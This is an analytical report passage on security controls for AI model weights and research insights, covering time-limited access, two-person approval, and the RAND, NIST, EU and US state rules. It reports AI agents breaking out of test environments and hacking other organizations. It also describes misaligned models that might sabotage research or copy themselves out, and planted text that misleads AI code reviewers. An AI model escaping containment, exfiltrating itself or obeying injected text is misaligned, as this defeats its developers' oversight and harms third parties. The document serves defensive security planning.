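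The draft's incomplete scope partly explains why it lacks an expiry rule. A company can configure expiring permissions in months, whereas a hardened building takes years. But approval software is also fairly quick to install, and the draft includes dual authorization. Adding FedRAMP High later wouldn't supply an expiry rule, because that baseline permits standing privilege. RAND's 2024 benchmark already rules out persistent access to weights at SL3, so a developer aiming for SL3 needs to add its own expiry rule.

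### Why knowledge is harder to gate than weights

On 20 July 2026, RAND published a report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues on "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. An example is a training recipe that reaches a given ability with much less computing power. The report draws on the judgement of 20 experts. Like the 2024 study, it describes likely protection but does not set a standard.

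Size is the most basic difference. RAND's suggested quota of one gigabyte per researcher per month would greatly slow the theft of weights, but a 2,000-character recipe takes up only about two kilobytes, so the same quota would allow 500,000 copies out each month. Even important ideas can be compact enough to leak in an overheard phone call, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the attention mechanism behind modern language models as an example.

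An idea also exists in several forms at once. The recipe might be in code, a design document, a chat thread, a slide and the memories of the dozen people who worked on it. A company can require a second person to approve access to the code repository, but it can't do the same for a conversation at a conference. Former employees can also remember the recipe after their access expires, and the experts judged it feasible for even amateur attackers to exploit them.

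Time helps the defender in one way, because some ideas lose their value within weeks as competitors find the same thing or something better. Others stay valuable for years, and a stolen technique that stays useful can improve several generations of a thief's models if the thief has the computing power and staff to use it.

### RAND's five levels for insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, matched to the same five classes of attacker as the levels for weights. A developer can choose different levels for its weights and its insights, for example the fourth for weights and the second for insights. The main principle is compartmentalization, which means dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it.

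| Level | What it adds on expiry | What it adds on approval |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Nothing specific to insights | Nothing specific to insights |
| ISL2 | Prompt removal of access when staff leave | Managers share sensitive research only with those who need it |
| ISL3 | Just-in-time administrator access | Documented approval to join a compartment, and keys split among several parties |
| ISL4 | Copies that expire | Two people or a team for the most sensitive insights |
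| ISL5 | No further rule | Two people for physical transfers between compartments |

The ISL3 rule on administrators is the clearest description of just-in-time access in either of RAND's reports. Each grant is short-lived, limited in scope and tied to a reason such as a repair ticket. Software removes the rights "across all relevant systems" after a period the developer chooses, and a log records their use. Administrators do routine work from ordinary accounts and switch to privileged ones only for particular tasks, times and systems.

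The rule also covers only administrative access. A researcher on a compartment's authorization list can keep reading its code and documents until someone removes her name, so ending her access depends on regular reviews. She poses at least as great a risk to insights as the administrator does.

Some of the other ISL3 measures reduce what there is to steal. Build systems assemble the sensitive parts of a technique only when a job runs, then remove or restrict access to the result, so an intruder who arrives between jobs finds only separate parts. At ISL4, exported copies and working files become inaccessible after a time limit, at the end of a project or when they lose contact with the network. This improves on expiring logins because it covers copies that someone has already made, though it doesn't cover photographs of the screen.

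### One request at each level

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with a fictional researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data and wants to know how the data mix affects the efficiency of another team's secret recipe.

With no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read. At ISL1, the company has secured its systems against outsiders, but an employee can still read all of another team's files. At ISL2, that team's leader gives her a summary of the relevant results.

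At ISL3, the compartment's owner must authorize the transfer. A team member writes a summary that omits the techniques themselves, and the monitoring system raises an alert because the two compartments have never exchanged material before. At ISL4, two authorized people must approve the request, and the requester's copy carries a hidden marker that would identify her if the copy leaked. At ISL5, the requester doesn't know who works on the recipe. Two researchers prepare the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff hand it over on a removable drive under a two-person rule.

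Dr. Chen keeps whatever she learns at every level, so most of the protection comes from limiting what she learns. The second approver is useful mainly for judging whether the summary reveals too much, which requires understanding the recipe.

These controls slow research. The experts mostly agreed on ISL1 and ISL2 but disagreed about whether the higher levels were worth the lost productivity. Those who wanted strong security generally accepted that it would be expensive.

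### NIST's unfinished overlays

NIST's AI overlays could eventually have more influence than either document, since federal agencies already use SP 800-53. The project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, lists five proposed uses: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. NIST changed the project's name in October 2026 because an executive order required agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".

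NIST aimed to issue a first public draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. A year later, the newest document on the project page was an annotated outline for predictive AI from January. None of the five overlays was final, so NIST had not yet added a time limit or dual authorization for AI systems through this project.

In that outline, NIST (2026) assumes that the organization already follows the Moderate baseline, so an overlay would have to add expiring privileges and dual authorization explicitly. NIST has asked for suggestions for further controls. The overlay for AI developers is the most natural place for these two, because NIST counts model weights among the components the project should protect. Organizations won't have to use the overlays, even if these controls are added.

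### AI agents as privileged users

An AI agent is a program that uses a model to plan and carry out tasks. An agent with credentials to change code or start training runs has privileged access, just as an engineer with those credentials does. Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned or compromised models as a distinct form of insider threat, since such a model might sabotage research or copy itself out of the developer's systems. But they left out measures specific to misaligned models, and the SL5 Task Force still deferred those measures in its June text.

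This is a significant omission because the draft's main use case is a company close to fully automating its AI research, where agents would do much of the work that the five sensitivity levels govern when people do it. The levels depend on background checks, interviews and signed agreements, which have no obvious equivalent for a model.

The draft still restricts agents indirectly. Experiments that models write and execute run in confined environments with limited privileges, outside the enclaves. The hardware limit on data leaving an enclave also applies equally to people and models trying to extract the weights. These measures contain an agent without relying on its good behaviour, which seems the right place to start, but they don't determine how long its credentials should last.

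Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify a different problem with coding assistants. An assistant that can search a company's entire codebase may suggest code from a compartment the user isn't allowed to open. This can happen even when the user's permissions are correct, because the assistant's are broader. In 2025, researchers showed a related weakness in GitHub Copilot Chat that let attackers extract private code and secret keys.

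At ISL4, developers working on sensitive insights may not use assistants that send data to outside vendors. This rule doesn't stop an assistant on the company's own servers from leaking information between compartments. A safer design would give the assistant only its user's permissions, and only for that session, though Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't list this measure.

Time limits also constrain agents less than people because agents work so fast. In a two-hour window, the engineer might run 100 commands, while an agent that runs one a second would run 7,200, too many for a colleague to review. Limiting what the agent may do therefore matters more than shortening its access, and human approval is best kept for a few actions such as exporting weights.

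NIST's text for AC-3(2) calls for "two authorized individuals", which most naturally means people, so a second agent probably would not qualify as an approver. The SL5 draft requires a vetted custodian for weight operations. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that attackers may plant text designed to fool AI systems that review code, and text that fools one copy of a model will probably fool a second copy acting as approver. NIST describes groups of agents as working "with limited human supervision", so it will have to specify in its planned overlay for them which actions still need a person.

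## One request for model weights under each document

Suppose the engineer now works for an AI developer that is opening a second data centre, and she asks to copy the full weights of its newest model there. Of the six documents, only RAND's SL3 benchmark clearly requires several people to approve her request. The SL5 draft requires two people for "weight operations", but the developer decides which operations count. Under the other four, she could make the copy alone, although two would normally end her access afterwards.

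### What each document would require

The comparison is partly hypothetical because CISA and the Defense Department wrote for government bodies. It also assumes that the developer does only what each document asks and that the engineer uses her ordinary, permanent account.

| Document | When her access ends | Who must approve the copy | Delay | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST High baseline | No set end while she uses the account and reviewers agree that she needs it | Nobody, once she has the privilege | None | Log of privileged functions |
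| CISA Optimal stage | When the task no longer needs it | No person, because software can authorize it | None | Automated analysis of user activity logs |
| DoD Target level | After a just-in-time grant where "possible", with no maximum length | No person | None | Monitoring and audit of privileged accounts |
| ISO 27001 | The company decides | The company decides | The company decides | The company decides |
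| RAND SL3 | She has no persistent access and must renew her permission periodically | Several people, including a key executive | A security review of no set length | Each copy monitored and recorded |
| Thiergart and colleagues, SL5 draft | No expiry rule | Two people, including a SenL-5 custodian, if copying counts as a weight operation | None set | Monitoring of custodians and a log of what escorted staff do |

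NIST leaves both dual authorization and AC-4(9) out of the High baseline. AC-4(9) requires people to review the information flows that the organization specifies, so it could also require a second person to review the transfer before the engineer gets the copy.

The records also differ in usefulness. CISA's model omits the specifics of logging, so an organization at the Optimal stage might analyse the engineer's logins closely without counting copies. SL3 sets the number of copies, which matters more than the length of her access. Over a 10-gigabit-per-second link, a one-terabyte model takes about 13 minutes to copy, so she could make nine copies in a two-hour window.

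Under the SL5 draft, she couldn't send the weights over the network. Thiergart and colleagues require each Weight Enclave to be within a single facility, and any transfer above the enclave's outbound bandwidth limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. Somebody would therefore have to carry a drive to a second enclave. Carrying it takes time, but doesn't guarantee anyone a set period to object.

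### The arithmetic of time limits

The inputs to this calculation and the next are illustrative. Suppose 20 administrators can copy the weights, the most that RAND allows at SL3. With standing access, each holds the privilege for all 8,760 hours of the year, for a total of 175,200 privileged hours. If each instead receives 50 two-hour grants a year, the total is 2,000 hours, or about 1.1% as many.

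That 1.1% is the chance that an administrator's stolen login carries the privilege at a random moment. The chance is much higher if the thief keeps control of the account. Each administrator receives a two-hour grant about every 175 hours. If the grants are evenly spaced, a thief who controls an account for 24 hours has about a 15% chance of catching a grant (24 hours plus the two-hour window, divided by 175.2), and one who controls it for a week has a 97% chance.

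Shortening every grant to one hour would halve the total to 1,000 hours but reduce the one-day thief's chance only from 14.8% to 14.3%. Halving the number of grants would reduce that chance to 7.4%. Against a patient intruder, reducing how often administrators need access therefore helps more than shortening each grant. A developer could do this by moving routine work to interfaces that don't expose the weights. Detecting stolen logins within hours would also help a lot.

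These figures don't apply to a dishonest administrator, who can request a grant whenever she wants one.

### The arithmetic of second approvers

Suppose each of the 20 administrators has a 1% chance of being compromised in a given year, meaning that a thief controls her account or that she helps the thief. If any administrator can copy the weights alone, the thief needs only one, and the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

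If every copy of the weights requires two of the 20 approvers, a thief must compromise two. If each approver has a 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that exactly one is compromised is 20 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹, or about 16.5%. Subtracting this from the 18.2% chance that at least one is compromised leaves about 1.7% for two or more. Requiring a second approver therefore cuts the risk by a factor of almost 11.

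The benefit of RAND's requirement for a key executive depends on how likely that executive is to be compromised. If one particular person among the 20 has to approve every copy, the thief needs that person and at least one of the other 19. The chance of that is about 0.17% if the executive's chance of compromise is 1%. But attackers can usually find out who the chief information security officer is, and they will concentrate on that person. If the executive's chance of compromise is 10%, the thief's chance is back at 1.7%.

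All of this assumes that one person being compromised doesn't make anyone else more likely to be, and that an honest approver always refuses a malicious request. The next table relaxes those assumptions one at a time.

| Assumption | Chance that a thief gets two approvals in a year |
|---|---|
| Twenty independent people, and honest approvers always refuse | 1.7% |
| A lone compromised administrator manages to recruit a colleague one time in ten | 3.3% |
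| An honest colleague approves a lone compromised administrator's request one time in five | 5.0% |
| All 20 approve copies from one shared workstation, which an intruder has a 5% chance of taking over | 6.6% |

The shared workstation is the most serious weakness here because an intruder who controls it can use both approvers' logins without deceiving or recruiting anyone. RAND prohibits sharing devices and accounts from SL1 upwards. Separate laptops can still share a weakness, for example if one technician can install software on all of them. Thiergart and colleagues address a similar problem in the links between SL5 sites by requiring two network encryptors in series, from different suppliers. A developer could similarly have different teams manage the approvers' devices.

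Collusion is harder to prevent by design. According to RAND, an adversary can persuade someone to do a small favour, such as copying one file, and then threaten to report them unless they keep cooperating. States can also train people to pass a company's hiring process and reuse them elsewhere, because many organizations select candidates in similar ways. If a state has placed one administrator, it is more likely to have placed another.

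Even so, the highest figure in the table is about a third of the 18% for a single approver. So a second approver is worth having even when the independence assumption is wrong, but a developer shouldn't quote the 1.7% as its actual risk.

### Automated grants and human approvers

At SL4, a developer has to reconcile CISA's Optimal stage, where software authorizes access, with RAND's rule that several people approve each full copy of the weights.

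Each approach has a good reason behind it. The 20 administrators would make 1,000 requests a year, or about four per working day, which a colleague could read carefully. But if a company has 2,000 employees and programs that each need one grant a day, and each request takes five minutes to review, the reviews take about 167 hours a day, or full-time work for about 21 people. Software can handle that volume, but it can't easily tell whether an engineer with a valid login and a plausible reason is lying.

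Both approaches can work together if software decides routine requests and people decide those on a short list of dangerous actions. Restarting a server or reading an error log would be routine. The list might include copying or exporting weights, using the keys that protect them, and changing the approval software or the list itself.

The engineer's request would then go through these steps:

1. She names the model, the destination, the reason and the number of copies, which is one.
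2. Software checks her role, her laptop and whether the destination is a registered data centre. It can refuse the request, but it can't approve it.
3. The chief information security officer and another trained person each approve the request from their own devices, and security staff review it.
4. Software issues a permission that works for one copy to that destination, then removes it when the copy finishes or after two hours.
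5. A log that she can't alter records the request, the approvers and the copy.

Most of the process, including the grant itself, is still automated. CISA tells agencies to consider risk, mission and operating constraints when they plan, which leaves room for a few exceptions even though its wording, read strictly, has software authorize all access.

Similarly, NIST's AC-4(9) allows human review to replace or complement automated filtering. Thiergart and colleagues use this control for data entering the SL5 environment. Software screens everything, and people review what it flags or can't classify. That works less well for weights going out, because the software might never flag a careful insider's request. Any request to export weights should therefore trigger human review, however normal it looks.

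The short list also has to cover partial copies. RAND warns that even a quarter of some models' weights might give a thief dangerous capabilities, yet its rule on several approvers mentions only the full weights. An engineer who needed two approvers for a full copy might instead make many small transfers that software approves one by one. RAND's separate limits on output are meant to prevent this. A developer that relies on automated grants would need a similar running total for each person and for the whole company. Thiergart and colleagues describe a related weakness in AI chips, where an attacker extracts data by combining operations that are each authorized.

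A rare action can also become routine. One speculative idea in the SL5 draft is to train a model across several sites by exchanging updates on physical media every day. If these exchanges counted as weight operations, two people would have to approve a transfer every day, and after a few months they might hardly look at what they were approving. The developer would then need stronger automated checks on the contents of each drive, as well as the two approvers.

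### Why the documents differ

Some of the differences in the table arise because the baselines and levels address different threats. NIST's baselines and RAND's SL2 don't address insider threats. RAND's SL3 does, and it is the first RAND level with a second approver.

But differences in threat model don't explain all the differences in the table. CISA's model assumes that an intruder may already be on the network, and the Defense Department expects attacks by foreign states, yet neither requires a second approver. The SL5 draft has the most demanding threat model of the six, but it has no expiry rule and lets the developer decide which actions need two people.

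The standards deliberately leave many of these choices to the user. NIST says organizations decide through tailoring whether they need the controls it assigns to no baseline. ISO 27001 similarly has companies choose controls to suit their risks. Such documents have to work for a hospital, a bank and a weather service, none of which has model weights to protect. RAND could name the copying of weights because it wrote about a single kind of asset.

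RAND notes that general security frameworks have moved away from fixed levels and towards letting each organization define its own requirements. This makes the frameworks easier to adapt, but organizations can then reach "wildly different conceptions" of what good security needs. With a very prescriptive framework, a security team may work through the list of requirements and neglect the weaknesses of its own systems. RAND considers the flexible approach reasonable, and perhaps beneficial, where an organization is mainly responsible for its own economic well-being, but problematic where its security affects society at large.

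That argument is persuasive for the engineer's request. If a retailer lets one administrator copy its sales records, the retailer and its customers bear most of the loss. Letting one administrator copy a dangerous AI model could harm people who have no connection to the developer and had no say in how the developer filled in the blank.

AI developers could narrow the differences between them without a new standard. NIST suggests that organizations that often work together agree on common values for its controls. Developers could use AC-3(2) to agree that copying all or part of a protected model's weights requires two named approvers. They could add AC-2(6) to end the engineer's permission when the approved copy is complete.

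## What laws and codes require of frontier AI developers

The EU, California and New York have laws that cover the security of model weights, but none expressly requires access to weights to expire or a second person to approve a copy. The EU's AI Act requires "adequate" protection and leaves most of the detail to a voluntary code of practice. California and New York require the largest developers to publish how they secure their weights and to follow what they publish. A developer that publishes a two-person rule therefore takes on a legal duty that a competitor with a less specific policy does not.

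### The AI Act's cybersecurity duty

The EU AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", meaning highly capable models that could cause large-scale harm. Since 2 August 2025, *Article 55* has required these companies to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

Article 55's cybersecurity clause doesn't mention weights or access. Recital 115, part of the Act's explanatory text, lists securing the weights and "cyber and physical access controls" among the ways to provide cybersecurity protection. But a recital only helps people interpret the law and doesn't create duties of its own.

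A company would struggle to call its security adequate if every employee could download its model weights, but it is much less clear whether one trusted administrator may copy them without a second person's approval.

It is also unclear how far the duty covers models before launch. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Thieves may most want a developer's newest model, and if someone stole it during testing, the developer could argue that Article 55 didn't apply yet. The recital suggests that the duty does apply before launch, since it calls for protection "along the entire model lifecycle", though only "if appropriate".

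### Security measures in the Code of Practice

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives companies a way to show that they comply with Article 55. Under Commitment 6, signatories agree to protect each model well enough to keep the risks from theft and unauthorized access acceptable, until they publish its weights or securely delete them. The commitment exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already public.

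Each signatory sets a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers it intends to stop. The goal must cover insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and "other expected threat actors". The Code doesn't name state attackers here, but a company with a leading model would find it hard to justify leaving them out. Because the goal includes insiders, it is closer to RAND's SL3 than to SL2, which doesn't cover them.

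Signatories also have to report how far their measures align with international standards or other guidance, and the Code gives RAND's report on model weights as an example. They don't have to reach any of RAND's levels.

An appendix lists the security measures. These are the most relevant to privileged access:

- Only people and software that need access to unreleased weights may have it. They must use multifactor authentication, and the signatory must check their authorization at least every six months.
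- The signatory keeps a register of every device and location that stores the weights, and gets an alert if someone copies them to a device it doesn't manage.
- It limits how many people can access the weights without going through a hardened interface, such as one with output limits.
- It runs background checks on staff and contractors who have or might get access to the weights, and periodically tests the integrity of its personnel.
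- It isolates models in sandboxes, because the Code treats a model that copies itself out of the company's systems as an insider threat.

The appendix also calls for "zero trust architecture", but doesn't specify a stage of maturity.

Under these measures, the engineer could copy the weights to a second data centre by herself. She would have to be on the authorized list and log in with a second factor. The company would have to encrypt the weights in transit and register the new location. The alert wouldn't go off, because the company manages the servers at both ends.

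Signatories arguably need a second approver anyway, because the Code requires them to meet their Security Goal, and following the appendix is only part of that. A signatory has trouble showing that it protects against insiders if one insider can copy the weights alone. It could reply that background checks, monitoring and a short access list reduce the risk enough, and the appendix partly supports this.

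Signatories may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, if they justify the change to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. A developer could therefore replace the six-month check with permissions that expire after two hours.

### What signing changes

Companies don't have to sign the Code, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that they can show compliance with the Act in other ways. Even following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" that a company has met its legal duties.

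Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the signatories of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice by August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55 of the AI Act if it provides a model with systemic risk, but it has to choose its own evidence to convince the AI Office that it complies.

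In practice, signing mainly affects what the AI Office sees. Signatories must give the office their unredacted safety and security framework within five business days of confirming it. They must also send a report on each model, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The report must describe the Security Goal, the security measures and how the measures meet the goal. Officials may therefore learn whether a company uses expiring access even if the public can't.

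### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), the AI Office can request information, evaluate models, request corrective measures, restrict a model's availability and impose sanctions. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

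By early September, the Commission had asked several leading developers about their security, including how they prevent people or other AI systems from stealing their models. A full answer would have to include who can copy the weights. The Commission has not published the replies, so the requests don't yet show what it considers adequate.

The first formal cases may instead concern AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic that broke out of test environments and hacked other organizations in the summer of 2026. The Commission is preparing formal investigations that could open in December or January, although a spokesperson would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies to its questions.

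These cases are about containing agents, so they may not settle how companies should control administrators. But they could clarify how far the research exemption extends, which also matters for the theft of unreleased weights. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers incidents during testing, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

### ETSI's standard for AI security

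The European standard *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), published by the standards body ETSI, grew out of a voluntary UK code. It covers AI systems generally, from a small company's chatbot to a frontier model, which may explain why its access rules are so broad.

Where weights could be confidential, ETSI says developers "shall put proportionate protections in place". Developers must also evaluate their access controls and identify "appropriate measures" to secure models and data. They must develop and tune models in dedicated environments with technical controls that enforce least privilege. AI systems, including agents, may have only the permissions on other systems that they need to function. ETSI doesn't require any of these permissions to expire or to have a second approver.

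In ETSI's documents, "shall" marks a requirement for anyone who claims to follow the standard. ETSI adopted EN 304 223 on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. That deadline doesn't apply to AI developers, who have to follow the standard only if a contract or law requires it.

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, a company that follows a "harmonised" European standard is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. EN 304 223 doesn't appear to have that status. ETSI lists the Act only as background reading, so following the standard may not satisfy the Act.

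### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have trained or started training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A model trained with less computing power falls outside the law's definition of a frontier model, even if it is very capable.

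These developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. It must describe how they approach ten subjects, including cybersecurity practices "to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders. SB 53 doesn't define "unreleased". The sensible reading includes the weights behind a public chatbot, because users can't download them, but a developer might argue that launching the chatbot released the model.

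New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar. Its final text is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which the governor signed on 27 March 2026.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| What the framework must describe about weights | How the developer "approaches" securing them | "In detail", how the developer "handles" securing them |
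| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

A new office in New York's financial regulator can write rules to implement the RAISE Act, and may consider further reporting and publication requirements. It could probably ask developers to disclose how long access to weights lasts, but its authority to set a maximum is less clear.

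The incident rules would miss many thefts. Both laws count the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury", though other catastrophic harm could qualify separately. If a thief copied the weights and only stored them, the developer probably wouldn't have to report the theft. SB 53 protects employees who work on these risks if they tell the attorney general that their company has broken the law, so the state may learn from them that a company ignored its own access rules.

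### Describing a practice and adopting one

Suppose one developer's framework requires two named people to approve every copy of the weights and ends the permission when the copy is complete. Another developer's framework commits it to restricting the weights to authorized staff and monitoring their use. If an authorized engineer at each company copies the weights without anyone else's approval, only the first company has broken its framework.

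California's attorney general could argue that the second framework gives too little detail to describe the company's practices, and New York's requirement for detail would make that argument easier. But a detailed account of a weak practice would still satisfy the duty to publish, so a company has a reason to promise less, as it does with SOC 2.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) contrasted California's law with New York's earlier RAISE bill, which would have required companies to have reasonable cybersecurity protections. Under that bill, the state could have challenged a weak practice even if the company had described it accurately. The 2026 amendment replaced the bill's text, and the final version has no general duty to adopt reasonable protections.

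### Federal pressure on the state laws

President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The Justice Department announced a task force to bring these challenges in January 2026. The law firm Alston & Bird suggested that a challenge to the RAISE Act might soon follow. It also noted that California requires companies to disclose information they would traditionally keep internal.

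The order doesn't set a federal rule for securing weights, and an executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. But SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it, so Congress or the courts could remove its publication requirement without creating a new one. NIST's planned overlay for AI developers wouldn't replace that requirement, because it will be voluntary.

### How a published promise becomes enforceable

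SB 53 requires a developer to follow a two-person rule for copying model weights if the rule is in its framework. If the developer publishes the rule only in a blog post, it can later drop it without breaking SB 53. If the rule is in the framework and an administrator copies the weights alone because the second approver is on holiday, the attorney general could sue for up to $1 million, even if nobody stole the weights. If the developer had also claimed that two people approved every copy, it could face a separate penalty for a materially false statement, unless it made the claim reasonably and in good faith.

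The ban on false statements also covers what developers say outside the framework about how they manage catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore break the law by claiming in a blog post that it has a two-person rule when it does not.

Neither state law specifies how to count violations. If an engineer working alone made nine copies and each counted separately, the maximum fine would be $9 million in California and $25 million in New York. If the copies counted as one violation, the maximum would be $1 million in either state, or at most 0.2% of a covered developer's revenue. A fine that small wouldn't deter many companies, though a public lawsuit might.

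Both laws also let developers change their frameworks. A company that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so it could apparently stop requiring a second approver and not tell the public until four weeks later. It may also redact details to protect its cybersecurity or trade secrets, but it must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why. Some secrecy is sensible because a list of approvers would help an attacker, but a company could publish its two-person rule without naming the approvers.

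The Code of Practice has a similar effect in the EU, because signatories commit to implementing the measures in their own frameworks. A signatory that ignored its own two-person rule would depart from the Code, and the AI Office could use that as evidence that its security was inadequate.

A promise to follow an outside benchmark is harder to enforce. If a developer's framework committed it to RAND's SL3, California could enforce that commitment, but a court might have to decide which actions need two approvers, because RAND's wording is unclear. The developer could avoid that dispute by stating in its framework which actions need two approvers and when access ends.

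## What Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to

Anthropic and OpenAI have described systems in which employees need someone else's approval to access model weights and lose that access after a limited time. Neither account gives the time limit or promises to keep these particular controls. OpenAI's most detailed account dates from June 2024. Anthropic's is more recent, but its threat model leaves out the employees who can request access.

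### Anthropic's two-party control

AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is Anthropic's name for the safeguards it applies to models that might help people with basic technical training obtain or make weapons such as biological ones. The company activated them for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as a precaution, because its tests couldn't rule out that the model needed them.

Anthropic's access rules began as plans in its October 2024 "non-binding descriptions" of safeguards it meant to build, which are still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). It wanted to "remove persistent, high-privilege access to model weights" through multi-party authorization and mandatory review of production code. Employees would get temporary access with only the permissions they needed.

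Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the access controls the company then built. To copy the weights to a second data centre, an engineer at Anthropic would have to authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification, and get authorization from a second party at the time of the request. Her permission would later expire automatically. The rule applies to "any employee needing access to model weights", so on paper it covers senior executives too.

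Anthropic's commitment is just-in-time elevation with a human approver, which no NIST baseline requires. The second party approves a person's access but not the copying. Anthropic doesn't specify who may be the second party, how many copies the person with access may make, or how long "a limited period" lasts, so it could be 20 minutes or a month.

Anthropic requires additional reviews on "some changes" to code repositories that contain model weights and security infrastructure. It also uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. This saves time, but RAND's SL3 calls for two people to approve updates to sensitive code, and Anthropic doesn't specify which changes get a second human reviewer.

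The other control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. In 2025 Anthropic called these limits "preliminary". It expected them to become low enough over time that stealing the weights before anyone noticed would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had already broken in.

### The employees Anthropic's threat model excludes

ASL-3 is supposed to protect model weights against "basic" insiders but not "sophisticated" ones. Anthropic defines these terms by access rather than skill. A basic insider has no access, persistent or temporary, to systems that process model weights. A sophisticated insider has persistent access to those systems or can request temporary access.

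Being able to file a request is therefore enough to make the engineer a sophisticated insider, even if she knows nothing about hacking. Anthropic requires her to get a colleague's approval, but doesn't claim that its safeguards would stop her if she were dishonest. It presents two-party control mainly as a defence against compromised accounts.

Anthropic widened this exclusion in the same month it activated ASL-3. Until 14 May 2025, its policy excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two reasons for the change. The weapons scenarios behind ASL-3 involve large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (prompting a model to ignore its restrictions) than through theft. It also argued that the "relatively small number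 of employees" who might be able to steal a model didn't significantly affect the risk.

The argument is reasonable if a thief keeps the weights private, but much weaker if the thief publishes them. One employee could then give everyone a copy without safeguards, and Anthropic could not withdraw that copy the way it can fix a jailbreak.

Anthropic's explanation has also changed. In 2025, it argued that protection against sophisticated insiders and the most capable states wasn't warranted. In its February 2026 Risk Report, it wrote that defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". The later explanation is more candid, and it implies that Anthropic would still lack this protection even if it decided that its models needed it.

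Another dispute is whether cloud providers' employees count as insiders. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post by a critic of the company, argues that the term can't sensibly include staff at Amazon or Google who have persistent access to the machines that process the weights. If the critic is right, the exclusion for insiders doesn't cover these staff, and Anthropic's standard should protect the weights from them as it would from other outsiders.

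That reading fits the ordinary meaning of the word. It also matters because a cloud provider's technician might not need to go through Anthropic's request system. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including insider threat protections and approval of access for model deployments, but its list of those controls doesn't mention expiry.

### What the February 2026 revision changed

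Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised in early versions to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

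Anthropic's own plan for weights is to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections. It adds that "specifics may change" but that its measures will be equally or more robust over time. The promise concerns overall strength, so Anthropic could replace the second approver with another measure it considers just as strong.

The ASL-3 security standard in version 2.2 of the policy called for access management and for minimizing access to weights, but didn't specify two-party control or expiring permissions. Those measures appeared in the October 2024 plan and the May 2025 description. The policy had never promised to require two people, so the February revision didn't withdraw such a promise.

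It did add a commitment that when a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic will either keep its practice in line with the description or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". The reports come out every three to six months, so if Anthropic dropped the second approver the day after publishing one, the public might not learn about it for six months.

Anthropic mentions RAND's SL4 only in its recommendations for the industry. It thinks developers will probably need security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" once models can replace the scarce experts needed to create novel biological or chemical weapons, or can automate AI research. In the case of automated research, it also recommends that developers prevent even malicious employees with the highest level of access, up to the chief executive, from causing catastrophic harm. This second recommendation would cover the engineer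 and everyone else whom ASL-3 excludes. But Anthropic says it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to following these recommendations.

The policy also has limited legal force. Anthropic addresses laws such as California's SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks, so California's power to enforce a two-person rule would depend mainly on whether those frameworks include one.

### Hourly re-authentication and the 2026 Risk Reports

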